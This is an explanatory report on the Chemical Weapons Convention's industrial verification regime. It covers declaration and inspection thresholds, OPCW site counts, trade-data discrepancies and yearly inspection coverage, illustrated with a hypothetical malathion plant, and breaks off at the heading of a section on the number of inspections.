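# How much of the world's dual-use chemical industry is declared and inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention

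## What states must declare and what inspectors may visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers it. States declare their chemical activity to the OPCW, and its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, sends inspectors to check the declarations. In the early decades, much of this work concerned arsenals. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023 (OPCW, 2025). Of the 229 inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024, 200 were Article VI inspections, which are routine visits to sites that handle chemicals for permitted purposes, mostly ordinary factories. How much of the world's chemical industry these visits reach depends on which plants states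 must declare and which of the declared plants the OPCW may enter.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers civilian industry because chemical weapons and civilian products share materials and equipment. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now make it in bulk to produce polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. Nerve agents are closely related to a large family of insecticides. A reactor that makes medicines or pesticides in batches can often make a different chemical the next month. If the treaty covered only finished munitions, a state could keep everything it needed to fill them. The treaty therefore lets states use toxic chemicals for industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes, and in return requires them to give the OPCW information and access.

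### The four categories

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how much commercial use they have and how closely they relate to chemical warfare. A fourth category covers plants whose products are not on any of the lists.

Schedule 1 lists the nerve agents, the blister agents and a few other substances with almost no civilian use. An exception is saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in medical diagnosis. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* allows a state to hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (such as testing gas masks). The state must make most of them at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. Britain's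 is at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that could serve as weapons or precursors and have limited commercial use. The rules in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* apply to any plant that produces, processes or consumes such a chemical, so an ink factory that buys thiodiglycol has the same duty to report as the factory that made it.

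Phosgene belongs to Schedule 3, the list of chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or that go into making weapons, and that industry makes in very large amounts. The rules for Schedule 3 plants apply only to production, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, so a plastics plant that uses phosgene is covered only if it makes the phosgene itself.

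The fourth category, "other chemical production facilities" or OCPFs, is by far the largest. It covers sites that synthesise unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", which means nearly any definite carbon compound apart from carbon's oxides and sulphides and the metal carbonates. A factory making the insecticide malathion, for example, falls into this category because its equipment could also be used to make chemical weapons. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* sets a lower declaration threshold for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that also occur in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt.

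Each category has an annual quantity above which a state must declare a site and another, usually higher, above which the OPCW may inspect it.

| Category | State must declare above | OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at the small-scale facility or at a facility for protective purposes; 100 g elsewhere | The same |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg of BZ, an incapacitating agent; 100 kg of any other toxic chemical on the list; 1 tonne of a precursor | 10 kg; 1 tonne; 10 tonnes |
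| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes, in total or of one such chemical |

For most OCPFs, the declaration and inspection thresholds are the same. The only OCPFs that states must declare but the OPCW cannot inspect are those that make between 30 and 200 tonnes of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine compounds. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold. These thresholds may not identify the plants that matter most.

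### One plant's year

Holme Works, a hypothetical factory in England, made 450 tonnes of malathion last year and no other organic chemical. It is an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) under the Convention.

In January its staff add up the year's output from production logs, stock counts and invoices. They enter the result in a database run by the UK National Authority, the government office that deals with the treaty (each member state has one). The authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It has 90 days from the end of the year to send the national declaration to The Hague, and it sent the one for 2024 on 18 March 2025. A Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant would also have to declare each autumn what it expects to make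 or use in the coming year.

The entry for Holme Works gives only the site's name, owner and address, its main activities, the approximate number of plants and a production range, here 200 to 1,000 tonnes. It does not name malathion. A Schedule 2 site, by contrast, must declare each chemical's name and structural formula, the tonnages made, consumed, imported and exported, and the purposes they served.

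The Technical Secretariat chooses OCPF and Schedule 3 sites by a weighted computer lottery. The weights reflect geographical spread and what the Secretariat knows about each site, and a site already visited under one category counts as previously inspected in the draw for another. No site may receive more than two visits a year under one category. Each country's annual limit is three visits plus 5 per cent of the number of OCPF and Schedule 3 sites it has declared, capped at 20. Britain had about 70 such sites in 2024, so its limit was six visits, and it received six.

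Inspectors must make a first visit to every Schedule 2 site above the inspection quantity within a year of its declaration. The Secretariat sets the frequency of later visits by risk, based on how toxic the chemicals are, how much of them the site stores, and how easily its equipment could be converted to make weapons. Schedule 1 facilities are subject to what the treaty calls systematic verification, which can include monitoring instruments left on site.

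Suppose the lottery picks Holme Works in September. The Secretariat must notify the British government at least 120 hours before its team arrives at the site, and the National Authority telephones the factory at once. Much of what follows comes from the UK National Authority's handbook for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Two to four inspectors land at a designated airport. British officials open the inspection mandate, the signed document that names the site and the aims of the visit, and check the team's equipment against a list of approved items. The team must reach the site from the airport within 12 hours.

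The visit opens with a briefing by the company, which may take up to three hours but usually takes one. The briefing is important because the declaration contains so little detail that the inspectors arrive knowing little or nothing about what the factory does or how. They agree a plan with their hosts and walk round the malathion plant, the control room, the warehouses, the laboratories and the waste treatment area. They usually also ask to see disused buildings and the first-aid room, where unusual antidotes or protective gear would presumably be a clue. Then they compare the records with the declaration.

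Holme Works may protect its trade secrets through "managed access". It can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, log off computers, or let the inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random instead of reading them all. Inspectors also have a weaker legal right of access at an OCPF than at a Schedule 2 site. At an OCPF they may see records where they and the host state agree that this will help, whereas at a Schedule 2 site the state must provide the records needed to show that nothing has been diverted. In practice, however, the British handbook tells OCPFs to have their production and sales records ready.

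After at most 24 hours the inspection stops, and the team has up to 24 more to write its preliminary findings. The form it fills in, from the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015), sets a column headed "declared" beside one headed "verified", with rows for the owner, the address, the number of plants and the production range. Inspectors have three ways of marking a discrepancy:

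- An out-of-date company name or a wrong product code leads to a recommendation to give better information in the next declaration.
- An undeclared plant, or a badly wrong tonnage, becomes an "issue requiring further attention", which stays open until the state has dealt with it.
- If missing records or locked doors prevent the team from confirming that the site is clean, it records an "uncertainty". This is rare and serious, since it tells every other member state that compliance at the site is unproven.

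The inspectors and the National Authority sign the findings. Before the team leaves, British officials check that its hard drives are blank and that it is taking no documents without the factory's consent. A final report usually arrives from The Hague within two weeks.

A Schedule 3 plant gets the same 120 hours' notice and 24-hour limit. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice, and the visit can last up to 96 hours. For Schedule 1, the Secretariat only has to give 24 hours' notice before the team enters the country, and the visit has no time limit. *Verification*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, lists the same notice periods and adds that Indian officials acknowledge a notification within one hour. Sites with more dangerous chemicals therefore get less warning, and inspectors can stay longer. The team and the host state can agree to extend a visit to any Schedule 2 or 3 site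 or OCPF.

### What a visit is for

At an OCPF or Schedule 3 site, inspectors check that activities match the declaration. They also check that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and especially that nobody is making one. At a Schedule 2 site, they must also establish that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a forbidden use.

Inspectors usually check scheduled chemicals with a mass balance. They start with the site's opening stock, add what it made or bought, subtract what it consumed, sold, lost or threw away, and compare the result with what is in the tanks. At a Schedule 2 site they can do this over three past years. At an OCPF they confirm only the previous year's total output, so a visit there gives weaker evidence about where any particular chemical went. Inspectors may also take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but do so only occasionally and mostly at Schedule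 2 sites.

Both aims concern a site that the government has itself declared. Singapore Customs, which explains the inspections to companies there, calls them cooperative and "not investigative". A routine inspection team has no authority to visit an undeclared factory, even if it suspects a violation there.

A member state that suspects another of violating the treaty can request a challenge inspection, which the other state must accept. The OPCW cannot start one itself. Inspectors can visit any site in any member state, declared or undeclared, with 12 hours' notice. The team, larger than for routine visits, may work round the clock for up to 84 hours. The UK National Authority writes that no state has ever requested or received a challenge inspection, although several have rehearsed one with the OPCW, and the OPCW records that no state requested one in 2024. In practice, inspection of civilian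 industry therefore consists of routine visits.

### Four different counts

Four numbers are easy to confuse, and the share of industry under inspection varies greatly depending on which one is used.

The largest is the number of all chemical plants in the world, which states do not report to the OPCW. It would include plants that only blend ingredients they buy, most makers of inorganic chemicals, and every producer below the declaration quantities. Some of this activity does appear in the national totals that states send to the OPCW. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 66 British organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals in 2025 and nine declared Schedule 2 activity. The OPCW sees only national totals for the smaller dealings in scheduled chemicals reported by 253 organisations, which include importers and exporters as well as manufacturers.

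Declarable sites are those whose activity exceeds the reporting threshold. The OPCW counts plant sites, each of which may contain several plants under one management. Its figure includes only the sites that governments have reported, so it misses any they overlooked or hid.

Inspectable sites are the declared ones above the inspection quantity. Mistakes in declarations led inspectors to make three OCPF visits in 2024 to sites that turned out not to be inspectable. At the end of 2024 there were 5,502 declarable and 5,072 inspectable sites, and inspectors had visited 200 that year.

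Holme Works could fall into any of the four groups. If it made 25 tonnes of malathion a year, the British government would not have to declare it to the OPCW. At 100 tonnes, the government would have to declare it, but inspectors could not make a routine visit. At 450 tonnes, it would enter the random draw for inspection, and OPCW inspectors would visit only if it were selected.

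## How many sites are declared, and how complete the count is

Of the 5,072 sites that inspectors could visit at the end of 2024, 4,441 were "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), the plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. This breakdown comes from an OPCW report dated November 2025, eleven months after the end of the period it covers.

| At the end of 2024 | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF | All categories |
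|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarable sites | 28 | 457 | 400 | 4,617 | 5,502 |
| Inspectable sites | 28 | 229 | 374 | 4,441 | 5,072 |
| States with declarable sites | 24 | 37 | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| States with inspectable sites | 24 | 24 | 31 | 80 | 80 |

States must declare 430 sites that inspectors cannot routinely visit, and more than half of these are Schedule 2 plants. The Schedule 2 threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for declaration, so half of the declared Schedule 2 sites are too small for routine inspection. Thirteen of the 37 states with Schedule 2 sites have none large enough for routine inspection. Only 4 per cent of declared OCPFs are below their inspection threshold.

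The totals are sums of the four categories. A site that makes both a Schedule 3 chemical and unlisted organic chemicals can be counted twice, so the number of separate sites is probably somewhat below 5,072. The other 113 member states have no declarable sites on record.

### The count since 2012

The number of declared sites hardly changed between 2012 and 2024. The figures below come from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2012* (2013) and *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), and from its annual reports on 2023 and 2024.

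| Inspectable sites at the end of | 2012 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | 169 | 208 | 226 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | 412 | 357 | 362 | 374 |
| OCPF | 4,289 | 4,264 | 4,356 | 4,441 |
| Total inspectable | 4,898 | 4,855 | 4,972 | 5,072 |
| Total declarable | 5,283 | 5,270 | 5,401 | 5,502 |

The totals in the table are sums of its rows, because two of the OPCW's printed totals do not match their rows. For 2023 the OPCW printed 5,152 inspectable sites, which is 180 too many. The count rose by 100 to 5,072 in 2024, but using the printed 2023 total would make it appear to fall by 80. For 2018 the OPCW printed 4,837 in one table and 4,851 in another. The two tables differ by 44 on Schedule 3 sites, so the dip in Schedule 3 that year may be smaller than it looks.

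The number of inspectable sites rose by 174, or less than 4 per cent, between 2012 and 2024, with 100 of those added in the last year. Most of the extra sites are probably in countries that already declared some, because 80 states had declarable sites in both 2012 and 2024, even though five states joined the treaty over the period. Either companies in those countries built new plants or officials noticed old ones, and the count alone doesn't show which.

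The number of declared Schedule 2 sites grew fastest, by about a third. Trade in Schedule 2 chemicals roughly doubled over much the same period, from 4,700 tonnes in 2011 to 9,336 tonnes in 2023, though it varies widely from year to year (it was 6,283 tonnes in 2022). Some of the newly declared sites were existing plants that governments had failed to report.

For Schedule 3, by contrast, the number of inspectable sites fell by 9 per cent while declared trade in the chemicals rose by three quarters, from 324,500 tonnes to 569,311. Production may have moved into fewer and larger plants, or a larger share of it may now cross a border. The trade figures are not enough to tell which, but they show that the number of sites is a poor guide to the quantity of chemicals.

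### What the rules leave out

Nobody can work out from the OPCW's figures what share of all chemical plants is declared, because the count leaves out plants below the declaration quantities. It also leaves out some very large plants, because sites that make only hydrocarbons are exempt whatever their size. A country's biggest petrochemical complex may therefore be missing from the count even though a small maker of dye ingredients is included.

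Member states have not agreed on whether plants that use living cells or enzymes must be declared. The treaty's rules for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) apply to chemicals produced "by synthesis", and the treaty does not specify whether fermentation counts. Including it could raise the total considerably. Ethanol is a discrete organic chemical and not an exempt hydrocarbon, so on this broad reading any distillery or fuel plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of it a year by fermentation would be declarable.

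There is a reasonable case for the broad reading, since the product is the same compound however a company makes it, and a rule that depends on the method would let a plant drop out of the count by changing its process. But fermentation tanks have little in common with the equipment for making nerve agents, and including many distilleries in the random selection for inspection would take visits away from plants that do have such equipment. In 2018 states gave presentations to one another on how their industries use these processes, according to the OPCW. They were still holding consultations on the subject in 2024.

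National rules also differ on how dilute a listed chemical must be in a mixture before a plant handling it no longer has to be declared. In 2009 member states agreed guidelines on this for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2. The OPCW then surveyed all 188 members twice on whether they applied the guidelines. Only 36 replied, and 22 of those had put the guidelines fully into effect by the end of 2012. At that time, identical plants in different countries could have had different duties to declare.

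Four states are outside the treaty and so have no duty to declare anything. Israel has signed it but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Eight states were outside it in 2012, but Angola, Myanmar, Somalia and Syria have since joined.

At least some industry in these countries uses scheduled chemicals. Members may not sell them Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, but Schedule 3 exports are legal. In 2023, seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three of these countries. The tonnages are small compared with world trade. In 2011 they totalled 2,054 tonnes, about half of it thionyl chloride, a common industrial reagent that can also be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents.

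Some treaty members have been late in filing even the initial declaration due when they join. In 2012, seven had yet to file, most of them small island states. By 2018 only Tonga was left, fifteen years late, and at the end of 2024 one member still had not filed. The missing declarations probably leave few chemical plants out of the count.

### What the OPCW can check

It is harder to tell whether governments declare everything the rules require, because the OPCW has no independent list of plants to check their declarations against. It relies on each government to find the plants in its territory, and a government without suitable laws may be unable to make companies report. The OPCW reviewed legislation in the 24 states that belong to the UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Fourteen had comprehensive legislation to carry out the treaty, five had partial legislation,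 and five had none, including two that were not parties to the treaty.

What the OPCW does have is some indirect evidence from the declarations themselves.

| | 2012 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that filed their annual declaration on time | 55 of 83 | 75 of 90 | 68 of 85 | 76 of 102 |
| Above-threshold transfers on which the two states disagreed | About 69% | 546 of 829 | 592 of 835 | 567 of 807 |
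| Inspections at sites that were not inspectable | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The share of states that filed on time fell from 83 per cent in 2018 to 75 per cent in 2024, but part of the fall may come from a change in which states are counted. The 2024 figure appears to include states that filed only to say they had nothing to declare, which the 2012 and 2018 figures leave out.

### Late declarations

According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 states met the end-of-March deadline for annual declarations in 2026, and 66 of them had something to declare. In 2025, 76 states met the deadline, and another 25 had filed for that round by March 2026, bringing the total to 101.

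Some states miss the deadline by days and others by months. In 2025 Belgium was one day late and Singapore four. Indonesia filed in August, and Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, a day short of a year late. The states with the largest chemical industries tend to file on time. China, India, the United States, Germany and Japan met both the 2025 and 2026 deadlines. Indonesia, Iran, Singapore and Viet Nam were among those that missed the 2026 deadline. Singapore, Ireland and Nigeria had warned the Secretariat that they would have difficulty meeting it.

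Counting states therefore makes the problem look larger than it is. A better measure is the share of OCPF sites whose entries states had updated. It was 97.4 per cent in 2018 and 99.5 per cent in 2024, so by this measure late paperwork affects very few sites.

When declarations are late, the Secretariat has to plan inspections from older information and may send a team to a plant that has closed or shrunk below the threshold. But even a declaration filed on time can leave out half the plants in the country. The filing date is evidence of how well a national office runs, but only weak evidence of whether the office has found all its plants.

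It also gives no information about states that file nothing, which numbered 91 of the 193 members in 2024. Most of them presumably have little or no relevant industry, but some non-filing states have turned out to be trading in scheduled chemicals. According to the OPCW, the records of 82 states for 2011 conflicted with those of their trading partners, and 18 of the 82 had submitted no national totals. Ten states had been in that position repeatedly over three years.

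### Imports and exports that do not match

When one member state sells a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both should include the sale in the national totals they report to the OPCW. The Secretariat adds up the year's trade in one chemical between two states and calls it a transfer. It records a discrepancy if the two states' figures differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical, which is 30 tonnes for all Schedule 3 chemicals.

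In the declarations that states filed in 2024, 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold (70 per cent) showed a discrepancy. The rate fell from 76 per cent for trade in 2008 to 66 per cent for trade in 2017, and has since risen.

Many of these mismatches are harmless. Suppose a German company ships 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to Brazil in December, the only such sale in either year, and it arrives in January. Germany reports it for one year and Brazil for the next, so the Secretariat records two discrepancies for one legitimate sale. The OPCW also found cases in which the two states had filed the same substance under different registry numbers or applied different national rules. If one state files late, the other's correct figure can look wrong. Member states had no common definition of "import" and "export" until 2008, when they adopted a voluntary one based on the physical movement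 of goods instead of customs procedures.

Transfers that only one side reports are more worrying. In the 2011 trade data, 101 of the 210 Schedule 2 transfers above the threshold and 207 of the 547 Schedule 3 transfers had a declaration from only one of the two states. In about two-fifths of cases, one government either had no record of a sizeable shipment or did not report it.

Whether such a gap points to a missing plant depends on the schedule. The Schedule 2 rules cover plants that use a chemical as well as those that make it, so an unrecorded import of thiodiglycol could well be going to a factory that should have been declared. A country that loses track of 100 tonnes of imported phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, has kept poor records, but the factory that used it did not have to be declared. Of the 546 discrepancies for 2017, 383 concerned Schedule 3. Most of the discrepancies are therefore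 weak evidence of missing plants in the importing country, though an unreported export might still come from an undeclared producer.

Perfect agreement between governments' trade figures would not prove that the site count was complete. Two governments can report the same shipment while the importer's government overlooks the plant that received it, and trade figures exclude chemicals that a company makes and uses in the same country.

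The Secretariat has tried several remedies. It worked with the World Customs Organization to give the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals their own international customs codes from 2017, so that customs officers can pick them out of general categories. In the same year it added a tool to its database that records the cause of each discrepancy and gives it a reference number, which lets two governments discuss a case without revealing classified details. The discrepancy rate for 2017 was the lowest of the years given above, but the improvement did not last. The rate is now about the same as when the OPCW wrote, in its 2012 summary, that discrepancies on this scale made it very difficult to monitor trade for signs of proliferation.

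### Sites that should not have been on the list

Inspectors sometimes arrive at a plant and find that it did not need to be inspected. This happened 65 times between 2010 and 2018, on about 3 per cent of Article VI inspections, and five times in 2023 and 2024 combined, on a little over 1 per cent.

The four OCPF cases in 2012 all came from misreading the rules. Two sites had treated blending ingredients as synthesis, although one of them turned out to be declarable for other production. Another had added up every intermediate it made, even though many of the steps took place inside a single plant, so its total was too high. The fourth made only explosives and was exempt.

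Because the Secretariat picks OCPFs partly at random, these visits allow a rough estimate of how many entries are wrong. Three errors against 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 would scale to about 100 of the 4,441 sites. With only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 280. The weights used in the random selection could also bias the estimate in either direction.

This estimate covers only sites that were declared by mistake, which inspectors can discover when they visit. It doesn't count sites that should have been declared but weren't, because inspectors don't visit those. If some officials mistake blending for synthesis, others may well make the opposite mistake and leave out sites that should be declared.

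States also declare more sites than they must, knowingly or unknowingly. At the end of 2012 the OPCW had 5,383 declared sites, 100 more than the rules required, and 91 of those 100 were Schedule 2 sites. The surplus doesn't make up for plants missing from the count, because declaring one factory unnecessarily does not bring inspectors to another.

### The search for undeclared plants

For Schedule 2, the Secretariat can look for undeclared plants by comparing a country's trade with its declared sites. If a country reports importing 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol every year but declares no plant that uses it, somebody is probably consuming it or reselling it. In a project that the OPCW described in its 2012 summary, the Secretariat searched five years of national totals for patterns that suggested further declarable activity.

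The Secretariat approached seven states in late 2011 and an eighth in 2012. One declared a Schedule 2 site that the enquiries had identified. Another declared two more, partly because of this analysis and partly because the Secretariat was already pursuing mismatches in that state's trade figures. Some of the others had not answered by the end of the year.

Three sites is less than 1 per cent of the 390 Schedule 2 sites declarable at the time. That share should not be treated as an estimate of how many were missing, because the method depends on national totals and some states did not send any. Still, a desk exercise covering eight states turned up unreported plants in two of them, so at least some omissions were easy to find.

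The same method does not work for OCPFs, because states do not report national totals for unlisted chemicals. The Secretariat tried economic statistics instead. In 2010 it found that the number of OCPFs a state declares tends to rise with the size of its chemical industry, its gross domestic product, chemical exports, workforce, research spending and number of organisations with a certificate for environmental management. A state that declares far fewer OCPFs than expected from these statistics may have missed some. The Secretariat updated the work in 2012 and said it could be used to spot possible omissions but not to draw detailed conclusions.

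Even with better data, this approach could not detect under-reporting that is equally common in every country. The Secretariat judged each indicator by how well it matched the number of sites that states had declared, and in 2012 it replaced one indicator with another that matched more closely. The comparison can therefore identify a country that reports less thoroughly than its peers, but if every country missed a fifth of its plants, the indicator would fit just as well and no country would stand out.

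When the Secretariat suspects an omission, it can write to the government, hold a meeting or offer training. In 2012 it sent 82 requests for clarification about trade discrepancies and 153 letters asking states to confirm that its records of their plants were current. These methods are suited to correcting mistakes and would do little if a government were hiding something, as Syria's former government hid parts of its weapons programme.

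Much of this work depends on the declarations database, which the Secretariat is rebuilding. In its report on 2023, the OPCW expected to finish the new system at the end of 2025. A year later, it said the project was 40 per cent complete and moved the date to the end of 2026. The Secretariat had also paused work on new software for analysing the data, which was about 60 per cent complete, because of other priorities.

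## What share of sites is inspected each year

There were 200 inspections in 2024 and 5,072 inspectable sites, which gives a coverage rate of 4 per cent. If that pace continued, the average time between inspections of one site, or revisit interval, would be about 25 years. Neither overall figure means much on its own because the four categories differ so much.

| 2024 | Inspections | Inspectable sites | Coverage rate | Revisit interval |
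|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 28 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 229 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 374 | 3% | 37 years |
| OCPF | 137 | 4,441 | 3% | 32 years |
| All categories | 200 | 5,072 | 4% | 25 years |

The OPCW reported equal numbers of inspections and inspected sites in every category, so no site was inspected twice under the same category that year. Excluding the three OCPF visits to sites that were not inspectable would lengthen that category's inspection interval from 32 to 33 years.

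### Why the overall average misleads

None of the four categories has an average interval between inspections near 25 years. Schedule 1 and 2 sites make up 5 per cent of the total but received 53 of the 200 visits, about a quarter. The other 4,815 sites received 147 visits, a rate of one visit per site every 33 years. For an ordinary chemical factory, 33 years is therefore a better estimate of the interval than 25.

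The overall rate can also stay the same while the rates for different types of site change. If the OPCW moved 20 visits a year from Schedule 2 sites to OCPFs, it would still inspect 4 per cent of all sites. But the average interval between inspections would nearly double for Schedule 2 sites, from 5.5 years to about 10, and fall only from 32 years to 28 for OCPFs.

The inspection rate can fall because governments' declarations have become more complete. If a large country found and declared 500 OCPFs that it had overlooked, and inspectors visited the same number of sites as before, the overall rate would drop from 3.9 to 3.6 per cent.

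Counting visits also understates how much attention Schedule 2 sites get, because a Schedule 2 visit in 2024 took about twice as many inspector-days as an OCPF visit (an inspector-day is one inspector deployed for one day).

### An average, not a timetable

Inspections for Schedule 1 happen at nearly regular intervals, at least in Britain. Only one British organisation has declared Schedule 1 activity since 2010, and inspectors visited in every odd-numbered year from 2013 to 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. This pattern continued during the pandemic.

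The Secretariat instead picks OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites for inspection by weighted lottery. If every OCPF had the same 3.1 per cent chance of a visit each year, regardless of earlier visits, about 73 per cent would go ten years without an inspection, and more than a third would go 32 years. A few would get two visits within five years. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real lottery gives some sites better odds than others and lowers the odds for sites already inspected.

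Between four and six British organisations declared Schedule 3 production each year from 2013 to 2021, but inspectors made no Schedule 3 visits to any of them. The last such visit in Britain was in 2012. At the 2024 coverage rate, a group of that size would receive about one visit in nine years on average, so having none was not especially unlikely. By 2025, no British organisation declared any Schedule 3 production.

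The 5.5-year interval for Schedule 2 is probably too short for sites that have already had their first inspection, because the 42 visits include compulsory first visits to newly declared sites. The number of inspectable Schedule 2 sites grew by only three in 2024, but more than three may have been new if others closed. If ten of the 42 visits had been first visits, for example, the remaining 32 would have been spread across the other 219 sites, an interval of nearly seven years.

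### Sites in more than one category

If a company makes large quantities of phosgene in one building and of an unlisted pesticide in the next, the OPCW calls this a mixed plant site. It counts the site twice among the 5,072, once under Schedule 3 and once as an OCPF. If inspectors come to check the phosgene, the OPCW records one Schedule 3 inspection and no OCPF inspection.

This makes the overall coverage rate look slightly lower than it is. The OCPF list alone has 4,441 entries, so there are at least that many separate sites. Coverage per separate site must therefore have been between 3.9 and 4.5 per cent in 2024, or one inspection every 22 to 25 years.

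The effect on an individual mixed site is larger. The phosgene company has a 2.7 per cent chance of selection in one draw and a 3.1 per cent chance in the other. If the draws were independent, inspectors would visit about once every 17 years, twice the rate in the table for either category alone.

However, the draws are not independent. Under a 2014 procedure, the "Alternative Approach to Verification at Mixed Plant Sites", a visit in one category also counts in the draw for the other, so the OPCW expects mixed sites to be selected less often. The interval for the phosgene company is therefore probably longer than 17 years.

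The procedure shifts some visits from mixed sites that have already had one to other sites, without reducing the total number. This seems sensible, since inspectors have the same aims at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. But a visit to a mixed site's pesticide plant makes a visit to its phosgene plant less likely, even if nobody has ever checked the phosgene declaration.

### The fall during the pandemic

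The OPCW carried out 241 Article VI inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The total fell by two thirds in 2020, when the pandemic restricted travel, and has not yet returned to its earlier level.

| Year | Article VI inspections | Coverage rate | Revisit interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 241 each year | 5.0% | 20 years |
| 2020 | 82 | 1.7% | 60 years |
| 2021 | 80 | 1.6% | 61 years |
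| 2022 | 160 | 3.3% | 31 years |
| 2023 | 196 | 3.9% | 25 years |
| 2024 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years |
| 2025 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years |
| 2026 (planned) | 210 | 4.1% | 24 years |
| 2027 (as approved in 2025) | 241 | 4.8% | 21 years |

The rates for 2015 to 2019 are based on the number of sites at the end of 2018, and those for 2020 to 2022 on an assumed total of 4,900. From 2025 onwards, the rates are based on the number of sites at the end of 2024.

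The OPCW carried out 918 inspections between 2020 and 2025, compared with the 1,446 it would have carried out at its earlier pace of 241 a year. The shortfall of 528 equals more than two years of inspections at that pace. About three quarters of it arose in the first three years. In the last three, the OPCW carried out about 200 inspections a year.

The 60-year interval for 2020 reflects a pace that lasted only two years. From 2015 to 2025, the OPCW averaged 193 inspections a year, which gives an interval of about 25 years. The 2024 figure is therefore a fair summary of the whole period, although inspections were more frequent before the pandemic.

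Britain's records show the same fall in one country.

| Britain, yearly average | Article VI inspections | Of which at OCPFs | Organisations declaring OCPF production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 87 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 74 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 69 |

Inspectors made fewer OCPF visits in Britain after the pandemic than before it, but Britain also had fewer plants to visit. Dividing visits by organisations gives a coverage rate of about 7 per cent a year before the pandemic, 2 per cent during it and 6 per cent since. These figures are approximate because one organisation can own several sites. Even so, the rate for British OCPFs is considerably higher than the world average of 3 per cent, mainly because the limit on visits to each country allows more visits per site in countries with few sites.

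### How states choose the number

The Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat, decides how many Article VI inspections the Secretariat will carry out each year. It does this when it adopts the budget, which covers two calendar years. The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, drafts the budget, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, considers the draft and submits it to the Conference. According to the OPCW (2024), the Director-General must also prepare a revised budget for the second year while the first is under way, so states can reconsider the number of inspections they have already approved.

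In November 2023 the Conference approved 200 inspections a year for 2024 and 2025. This number was temporary, and the Conference expected to return to 241 in 2026 (OPCW, 2023). In November 2025 it instead approved 210 for 2026 and postponed the return to 241 until 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

The paragraphs that set these numbers do not mention how many sites exist or the probability of detection, meaning the chance that inspectors reach a violating site and recognise the violation. The history also suggests that states did not calculate the numbers from either. The total stayed at 241 for five years, and states have since approved totals of 200, 210 and 241 within a four-year period, while the number of inspectable sites has grown by only 4 per cent since 2018.

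States could derive the number of inspections from a goal, such as giving every OCPF an even chance of at least one visit in ten years. If all sites had equal odds, each would need a 6.7 per cent chance of a visit each year. That would require about 300 OCPF inspections a year, more than twice the number in 2024. A less demanding goal would require fewer, but there is currently no stated goal for judging whether 200 or 241 is enough.

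Setting the number of inspections through the budget has some merit, because governments can agree on it without estimating how likely inspectors are to recognise a violation on site. A detection target requires that estimate, and governments could argue about it for years. With a fixed number, the Secretariat also knows how many inspections it must carry out, and in both 2024 and 2025 it carried out exactly the 200 that the Conference had approved.

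### The argument over 241

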